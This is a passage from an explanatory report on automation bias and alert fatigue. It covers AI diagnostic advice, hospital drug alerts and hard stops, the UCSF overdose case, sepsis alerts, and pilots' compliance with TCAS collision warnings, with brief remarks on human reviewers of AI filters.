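The largest of these studies compared lay people with doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An AI model gave each person ten correct answers and two wrong ones. Some saw only the answer and the model's confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

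With the written explanation, correct advice raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. With the bare answer, the changes were smaller, at 8.6 and 14.6 points. A fluent explanation therefore made people more likely to follow the model whether or not it was right. They still gained overall, because the model was right 83.3% of the time:

0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 ≈ 7.6 points

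If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the explained advice would stop helping once the model's accuracy fell below about 61% (21.1 ÷ 34.5). An average improvement can hide serious losses when the machine is wrong.

The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin conditions without a list of options. AI help raised the share who put the right condition first by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes this to experts testing an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

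This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without help, the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues also compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task and classed more of the students as deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A doctor with average unaided accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong (0.885²), and could be classed as deferential just for lacking knowledge.

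Other evidence suggests that expertise partly protects people from overtrust. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below its unaided level. Specialists may therefore have an advantage partly because they can check advice quickly. If so, a developer who knows the database is better protected than an equally skilled developer who has never seen it.

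Seeing the AI's answer first may also make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues found that the rate of deference was 19 points higher among doctors who saw the AI's answer and its written explanation before forming their own view. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, and the measure of deference has the weakness just described.

A warning about the advice itself can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The trial tested these cues together, so it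 can't show which one helped. The traffic light is also an advisory flag, so it could create its own automation bias if all the models missed the same errors.

### When AI support works

To reveal over-trust, researchers in these experiments plant many more errors than a good system would make. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what can happen under ordinary conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists in about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers and the usual method 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that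 the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less frequent with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Unlike a pop-up warning, the software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to one radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

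So at least one radiologist read every mammogram, even when the score was low. The marks appeared during a task the radiologist was already doing, whereas a pop-up usually interrupts someone who has already made a decision. The software had some authority, since a high score brought in a second reader, but it had no power to make a diagnosis. Too high a score led to one unnecessary reading, while too low a score could leave a cancer with one reader instead of two.

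The trial measured how the whole system affected cancer detection, but not how radiologists responded to wrong marks. Some radiologists may have followed wrong marks even though the system as a whole found more cancers. A different arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided that risk by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it.

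Outside screening, the evidence on working with AI is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know more than the AI can tell which of its answers to reject. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with current language models.

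Combining people with a machine can also fail because people trust the machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

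Doctors also don't always absorb what an AI system gives them. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could barely tell notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test how doctors handle planted errors.

### A person behind a very good filter

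Ignoring flags and trusting silence can come from the same learning process. People learn how often each signal from a machine is right and rely on it accordingly. In the earlier example, a flag was right 9% of the time and silence was right 99.999% of the time. A developer who learned both rates would dismiss most flags and read almost no unflagged commands, and so could dismiss a correct flag and miss a harmful unflagged command within the same hour.

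Improving the detector removes the operator's reason for dismissing flags, but it also gives the operator more reason to accept them without reading them. Students in the simulated chemical plant often did this with their more reliable alarms.

This affects how much safety a human reviewer adds. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous commands, and a person working alone would miss 3%, like the unaided students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment. If the person stayed as alert with the filter as without it, the two together would miss 3 dangerous commands in 10,000 (1% × 3%). But the students with an aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to report. At that rate, the filter and the person would together miss 41 in 10,000, about 14 times as many.

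Even so, 41 misses is far fewer than the 300 the person would miss alone. A good filter backed by an inattentive person can be much safer than an attentive person with no filter, but it is a mistake to count the inattentive person as a full second layer of protection.

More diligence is unlikely to solve the problem. In the worked example, one of the 98,902 commands the filter passed was dangerous. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 275 hours, and people often miss targets that rare even when looking for them. Awareness may not be enough either. The EU's AI Act relies partly on it, but the doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output and still followed planted errors.

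It makes more sense to direct reviewers' attention to where it can change the result. A company could send the riskiest unflagged commands to a second reader, as the Swedish programme did with mammograms, and plant occasional failures so reviewers see the filter make mistakes. It could also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the filter's, though the evidence for that is weaker.

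The person who confirms flags needs similar help. Suppose 99% of the flags from an AI company's misuse filter are correct, and a reviewer must approve each account suspension. The reviewer will soon learn that approving is almost always correct, and may approve the hundredth suspension, of an innocent user, as quickly as the other 99. Showing the reviewer the same evidence that led to the false flag may not help. The innocent user has a better chance if the reviewer also sees information that the filter didn't have, such as the user's own explanation.

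## What did hospitals learn from warnings that can be clicked away and warnings that cannot?

Much of the evidence on ignored alarms comes from laboratories, where a wrong decision hurts nobody. Hospitals have used both kinds of warning in the care of real patients. Doctors have worked for more than twenty years with warnings they can dismiss, and some hospitals have also tried warnings that stop an order from going through.

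### From an order to an alert

Hospital doctors usually order drugs on a computer. Software checks each order against the patient's record and a list of known hazards. The new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, or the patient may be allergic to it. The dose may be outside the normal range, or too high for someone with weak kidneys. If the software finds one of these hazards, it shows a warning, often in a pop-up box (Pharmaceutical Press).

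*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear during prescribing. In 56 of them, the alerts were interruptive, meaning the prescriber had to respond before continuing. Passive alerts appear on the screen but need no response.

With some soft stops, the doctor has to pick a reason from a menu. Hard stops don't always forbid the drug. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes some that release the order once the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or a specialist.

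Clinicians receive a lot of warnings, and many arrive at a bad moment. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare research, cites a study in which primary care clinicians in the veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts a day. A junior doctor told Newton and colleagues about opening a patient's chart for one purpose and being prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not the priority just then. The doctors they interviewed typically dismissed such prompts at once.

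### What override rates hide

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the research on drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and another meta-analysis found an average of 90%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 6,551 overrides among 7,098 interaction alerts (92.2%) at a hospital in Saudi Arabia.

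The reasons the Saudi doctors gave make this figure look less alarming. For 33% of the overrides they chose "will monitor as recommended", and for another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. In these cases, the doctors went ahead with the order but said they would follow the warning's safety advice. If they all did so, doctors acted on about 63% of the alerts rather than 8%. That assumption is doubtful, because choosing the first plausible reason on the menu is also the quickest way to close the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that reasons like "will monitor" reveal little about alert fatigue.

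Expert reviewers can judge whether an override was right, but their verdicts vary widely between studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers studies in which reviewers considered anywhere from 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. Two intensive care studies from about the same time reported 0% and 82%. The results probably differ because the hospitals showed different alerts and the research teams wrote different criteria. Careless reviewing is a less likely explanation, since reviewers within the same study nearly always agreed with one another.

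The type of alert also matters. One study in that review, by Nanji and colleagues, looked at several types in the same outpatient clinics. The last column of the table below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate, assuming the overrides the reviewers checked were typical.

| What the alert warned about | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
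|---|---|---|---|
| The patient already has this drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction with another drug | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged nearly all of the allergy overrides right and nearly all of the kidney overrides wrong. A hospital that tracked only its override rate would miss this difference.

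AHRQ reports a similar pattern at one hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts for inpatients in three years. Almost all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about a patient's kidneys or age were not.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates in a group of practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers checked eight overrides of drug interaction warnings from each provider and found 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drug combinations.

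The statistics seldom show whether alert fatigue explains these overrides, partly because researchers rarely define the term, but Ray and colleagues suggest a useful test. If doctors had stopped paying attention, they would override every type of alert at about the same rate, whatever its importance. The outpatient doctors in the table overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts and 60% of interaction alerts, so they were telling alerts apart to some extent. They may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have presented it badly. If so, showing fewer alerts would help less than making the severity obvious, and could remove some that patients need.

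### More alerts, or the same alert again?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether overload or habituation better explains why clinicians ignore alerts. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

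Clinicians with more patients or more visits showed no measurable difference in how often they accepted alerts, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance of acceptance.

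If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8% (0.20 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the clinician would accept 0.49 per visit.

The study can't show that getting more reminders causes doctors to respond to fewer of them. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave doctors less time to deal with them, and the researchers had only a rough measure of illness to adjust for this. They also couldn't check whether each of the more than one million alerts was relevant. A doctor who decided in March that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider in June, so some of the lower response to repeated alerts may be good judgement.

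Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months and found no steady fall in acceptance, whereas the phone users' responses to an unchanging warning declined within three weeks. But they also cite a study of alerts that invited doctors to enrol patients in a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts to begin with, so acceptance had little room to fall.

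### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disorder went into a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a colonoscopy. He should have received one tablet of the antibiotic Septra but received 38½. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. He said in a UCSF interview, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), that the hospital had the best computer system money could buy.

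The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to correct the original order. According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the doctor meant to order 160 milligrams in total and typed 160. But the ordering screen had kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams.

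The software correctly raised alerts about the dose, but the doctor dismissed them. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ. The pharmacist also let the order through. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that clinicians saw a great many alerts, often about trivial matters, and that the system did not separate serious errors from minor ones. A potentially fatal dose therefore produced much the same warning as a harmless discrepancy.

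A robot then packed the tablets, and the order reached a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) recounts that the nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, the nurse scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed the dose. The nurse thought the boy might be in a research programme. Hours after swallowing the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he later recovered.

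The doctor and the pharmacist dismissed correct warnings. The nurse then trusted a barcode scan, which could confirm only that the tablets matched the order and so could not catch an error in the order itself. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

*10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a second case, in which a patient at a rehabilitation centre had an order for ten times the intended dose of the heart drug digoxin. The software warned the pharmacist that the order exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy required a call to the prescribing doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and the patient died.

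Nobody knows how often ignored alerts harm patients, and AHRQ notes that few studies measure this harm. Only five of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* looked for it, but all five found more drug-related harm after inappropriate overrides.

### Repairing the advice

AHRQ lists several ways to make advisory alerts more useful, and most of them address something that went wrong in San Francisco. Hospitals can delete alerts that have no clinical importance. They can rank the rest by severity, make the serious ones look different and let only those interrupt. They can also use more of the patient's record, for example by warning about a kidney-damaging drug only when the patient's test results show a high risk.

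Hospitals have to delete a large share of irrelevant alerts before a doctor's experience changes. In the earlier emergency department example, only 28 of 382 alerts were relevant. If the hospital had removed half of the irrelevant alerts and kept every relevant one, about 14% of the remaining alerts would have been relevant (28 of 205). To make half of them relevant, it would have had to remove 92% of the irrelevant ones.

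Overrides fell at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis after a team removed unnecessary alerts and added information to those about the most important interactions, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site. The Harvard-affiliated practices had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and their doctors accepted 40% of the rest. That is about twice the average implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' pooled figure, but the comparison is between different hospitals, not the same hospital before and after a change.

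Who receives an alert may matter more than how it looks. Hussain and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review, summarised by AHRQ, that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue. A pharmacist can resolve many questions about doses and duplicate orders without interrupting the doctor. This approach has limits, since the orders in both overdoses also got past a pharmacist.

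Hospitals can also learn from the errors that alerts failed to prevent. AHRQ describes researchers who searched records automatically for antibiotic overdoses, many of which had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to refine the alerts and eliminate some useless ones. Searching for dangerous orders is a better way to find out which alerts matter than tracking the override rate, which only measures how often clinicians dismiss alerts.

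*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues) reviewed nine studies of family doctors' views on alerts. The doctors valued alerts as a safeguard, especially on busy days, but disliked having to respond to so many, and some considered the constant interruptions a danger to patients. They wanted clear colours to show the level of risk and more information about why an alert had appeared. The studies used interviews and surveys rather than trials, so they don't show whether these changes would work.

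Software developers also hesitated to remove alerts because they could be liable if a patient came to harm without the warning, according to a 2016 commentary cited by AHRQ. An extra alert carries little such risk for the company, but it gives doctors more to read.

Despite these complaints, advisory alerts do seem to improve prescribing. Bell and colleagues found a benefit in 58 of the 69 studies they reviewed. Alerts can help even when doctors override most of them, since a doctor who overrides 80 of 100 alerts may still change 20 orders. But most of the studies were of poor quality, and the more rigorous designs gave weaker results. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed trends over time, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials.

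Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. Seven found some benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In one randomised trial from the Netherlands, patients spent less time in intensive care. So better prescribing sometimes leads to better health, but it is risky to assume that an untested alert will have this effect.

### When the order doesn't go through

If doctors dismiss correct warnings, an obvious remedy is to stop them from doing so. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. They chose two drugs that increase the risk of bleeding when taken together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions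 that researchers had shown to matter.

The trial covered 1,981 clinicians, mostly junior doctors. Half of them, if they tried to order both drugs, saw a message that the order could not go through because of a significant interaction. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get round this by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a type of pneumonia that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but doing so was deliberately inconvenient. The other clinicians worked under the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had ordered both drugs.

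The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the blocking group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the comparison group (20 of 148), which used the usual system.

However, it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times. None of the four came to harm, Penn Medicine reports, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months.

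The same board had at first rejected the trial because its members thought the block would so obviously work that leaving half of the clinicians with phone calls would be unethical. They allowed the trial only with monitoring for harm, without which the delays might have gone unnoticed.

Bell and colleagues' review describes the warfarin delays as inadvertent. For example, a doctor might have cancelled the warfarin so that the antibiotic order would go through, then forgotten to restart it. A doctor who clicks away a pop-up warning can keep the original plan, but a block forces the doctor to make a new one, possibly in the middle of a busy shift, and that can introduce new mistakes.

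The trial's measure of success also favored the block. The trial counted a success whenever a clinician gave up on an order for ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug, so a harmful delay could have counted as a success. Ten minutes may also be too little time for a pharmacist to notice a dangerous pair of orders and phone the doctor, in which case the trial underestimated how well the usual system worked. The reported results count orders rather than bleeds, so they don't show how many patients the block protected.

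If we take the results at face value, the block prevented about 85 more reorders than the phone calls would have (43.7% of 194). It delayed urgent treatment four times, or about once for every 21 extra reorders it prevented. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those patients would have bled, and how badly, compared with the risk of a three-day wait.

Penn Medicine went back to calls from pharmacists. About 300 of its patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons such as HIV. The trial's designers had made an exception for the patients most predictably in need of the combination, but it did not prevent the four delays.

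Hard stops suit extreme doses better than risky drug combinations. Hundreds of patients a year may have a reason to take warfarin with this antibiotic, but it is hard to imagine one who needs 38 tablets of it at once. A block at ten times the usual dose would have stopped the San Francisco order and would almost never have stopped a dose that a patient needed. A lower limit would catch smaller errors, but it would also block more unusual doses that were intentional.

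Powers and colleagues reviewed the research on hard stops in 2018. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but warned that hospitals need to look for possible harms and involve users throughout the design. In two of the studies they reviewed, clinicians accepted the blocks well, and the researchers in one of them attributed this to the blocks being rare. If that is right, a hospital can't make all its alerts safer by turning them into hard stops. Each new block would make clinicians less tolerant of the existing ones, and clinicians in a hurry would have reason to look for workarounds.

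More recent research has not established how often blocks do harm. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues collected up to 2023, only the Philadelphia trial had stopped early because of unintended consequences. One other study, of an alert system in Greece, found a rise in infections after surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. However, most of the studies did not report patient outcomes, so they could not have detected this kind of harm.

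### Sepsis alerts

A block works only if there is an action to stop. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the danger is that nobody acts in time. Software can warn that a patient may be developing it, but someone still has to examine the patient and start treatment. Hospitals therefore rely on advisory warnings for sepsis, and the results have ranged from poor to impressive.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, which also supplied San Francisco's records system, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had the condition, so doctors would have had to check about eight of them to find one case. Epic later overhauled the model.

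Adams and colleagues reported better results in 2022 for a different system, used in five American hospitals. They studied patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before any antibiotics were given. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The study was not randomised, so some of the gap may have another cause. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients whose illness was easier to recognise, or on wards with more staff.

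Stronger evidence comes from a later trial by Arabi and colleagues (*JAMA*, late 2024), which introduced sepsis alerts in a random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The alerts used a simple rule based on a few vital signs, not a machine-learning model. Patients on wards with the alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alerts could not start treatment, and doctors could dismiss them.

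## What did aviation learn from warnings pilots can overrule and automation that overrules pilots?

Unlike doctors who get a sepsis alert, airline pilots must follow a collision warning, with few exceptions, though in many aircraft nothing physically forces them to. Other systems take control from the pilot. One has saved a dozen fighter pilots, while another repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners that crashed, killing 346 people.

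### From a traffic alert to an order

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control, estimates when each will come closest and warns the pilots in two stages.

The pilots first get a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach according to the *ACAS Safety Letter*. It helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible instruction. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their instructions so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

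A TCAS instruction to climb or descend calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, explain that TCAS times its instructions on the assumption that pilots start to respond after five seconds and then change vertical speed at a standard rate. The system reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction.

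Despite its name, a resolution advisory is close to an order. In its guidance, IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to follow it even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. It is still an advisory flag in the sense used so far, because the pilot usually flies the manoeuvre and can do something different.

Resolution advisories are also rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours in busy European airspace. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, whereas some doctors get more than 100 alerts a day. If pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories, it can't be because they get too many.

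### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski, the same two researchers from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, later published a fuller analysis, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). They used a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because pilots may have no time to respond to shorter ones. The radar data lacked the details needed to judge 144 of these. Of the other 1,032, pilots followed 38% correctly, and in 34% they flew in the opposite direction to the one advised.

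The second figure comes largely from the researchers' strict measure of compliance, which checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Of the 348 "opposite" responses, 315 were to instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off. The pilot takes the five seconds that TCAS allows, then slows the climb at the standard rate. Three seconds later, the vertical speed has fallen by about 1,450 feet per minute, but the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The strict method would count this as flying the wrong way, even though the pilot did what the designers of TCAS expected.

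The researchers therefore added a second method, which allows for reaction time and acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
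| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

IATA now recommends the second method to airlines. It removes nearly all of the opposite responses, but pilots still failed to fly 45% of the instructions correctly. They did worst on instructions to climb, following only 30%, and to descend, following 34%. After eight seconds, they had not responded at all to nearly a quarter of each type. Compliance with these instructions was no better after 12 seconds.

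When TCAS strengthened or reversed its first instruction because the danger had grown, pilots failed to follow the new instruction more than half the time by the strict method, though there were only about 30 such cases.

Radar data cannot show what the pilots saw or why they acted as they did. The radar updated only every four seconds, so the researchers couldn't time responses exactly. They also couldn't measure how much danger most of the poor responses caused. In the closest encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed an instruction to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The average was 295 feet after a weak response and 60 feet after an opposite one. These averages come from only four, 12 and two cases, respectively.

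American and European estimates can't show which pilots follow TCAS instructions more often, because the studies measured compliance differently. Londner and Moss cite an American radar study that put compliance at 41% for climb instructions and 59% for descend instructions, compared with 22% and 25% by EUROCONTROL's strict method. The American researchers counted pilots as compliant if they reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. That is about a quarter of the vertical speed that TCAS calls for, and nearly twice the time that EUROCONTROL allowed.

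Londner and Moss applied the same lenient standard to 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016 and found that pilots complied in 56% of them. Compliance fell to 7% when pilots approaching parallel runways were instructed to reverse their vertical direction. Nearly all of those instructions were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

### Why pilots don't comply

EUROCONTROL also asked pilots for their reasons, and *TCAS RA Survey* summarises 3,800 responses from 90 countries over the five years to 2017. The most common reason for not following an instruction was that the pilot could see the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye (45% of cases). In another 15%, the instruction ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground.

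The researchers estimated from the pilots' answers that pilots fail to follow about 11% of resolution advisories, far fewer than the radar data suggest. Pilots who responded slowly or weakly may have believed they had complied. The survey was also voluntary and relied on respondents' memories of the previous five years.

Regulators disagree about whether pilots may disregard a TCAS instruction because they can see the other aircraft. American rules allow this if the pilots have definitely identified the aircraft and can keep safely apart from it. The survey's analysts applied the standards of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, and did not accept this reason. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be about to move because of their own TCAS instruction. In 2011 a Finnair crew kept a Thomas Cook aircraft in sight but didn't follow an instruction to climb.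 The Thomas Cook crew, who had correctly started to descend, then received a new instruction to climb.

Many pilots also learn that resolution advisories often occur when nothing is wrong. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) studied 36,689 of them near large American airports. About three-quarters probably arose from normal, legal spacing between aircraft. American procedures allow some aircraft to pass 500 feet above or below each other. TCAS issues an advisory if it expects aircraft on converging paths to pass within 600 feet vertically, or within a larger distance at high altitudes, so two pilots can trigger one while both are flying exactly as planned.

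In about 85% of the encounters with legal spacing that the researchers could classify, the unnecessary advisory only required the pilot to keep the current vertical speed or reduce it. A pilot who ignored an unnecessary instruction to climb would often have come to no harm. As with drug alerts, we therefore can't tell from a low compliance rate how many of the decisions were bad.

However, the case for following every collision-avoidance instruction is much stronger than it is for most drug alerts. An unnecessary climb usually wastes some fuel and time and gives the controller extra work, while ignoring a correct instruction could kill hundreds of people. The pilot also has only a few seconds to decide, too little time to check the instruction reliably. Even if very few of these instructions prevent a collision, it makes sense to require pilots to follow them all unless doing so would be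 dangerous.

### False alerts in the control room

Air traffic controllers also receive collision warnings, which have provided one of the few tests of the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records around 497 alerts at five American control centres to check whether each alert correctly predicted that two aircraft would come too close, and whether the aircraft then changed course.

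Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late. Aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at those centres either.

The main reason may be that controllers didn't depend on the alerts. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before an alert appeared. They can also check an alert with a glance at the screen, and in the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, the cry-wolf effect almost vanished when students could check each alarm. The alerts were also fairly accurate, with more than half true, compared with 7% of the drug alerts in the emergency department review. However, five centres are too few to rule out a modest effect, and centres with more false alerts may have differed in other ways.

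A less accurate system produced more signs of trouble. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the software had failed to match two position signals from the same aircraft and treated it as two. Seven of the 26 controllers they surveyed said they suppressed these alerts. The other 19 said they still examined each alert before acknowledging it, though they may have overstated how careful they were. No accidents or near misses followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate alerts.

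Pilots may be more vulnerable than controllers to a cry-wolf effect because they have other work to do and see less of the surrounding traffic. In the simulator experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alerts became more common. They also did better at their main task of controlling the aircraft, which suggests they had moved their attention away from the alerts.

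### Two crews, two sources of orders

Pilots may also receive conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller. This happened near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were approaching each other at the same altitude.

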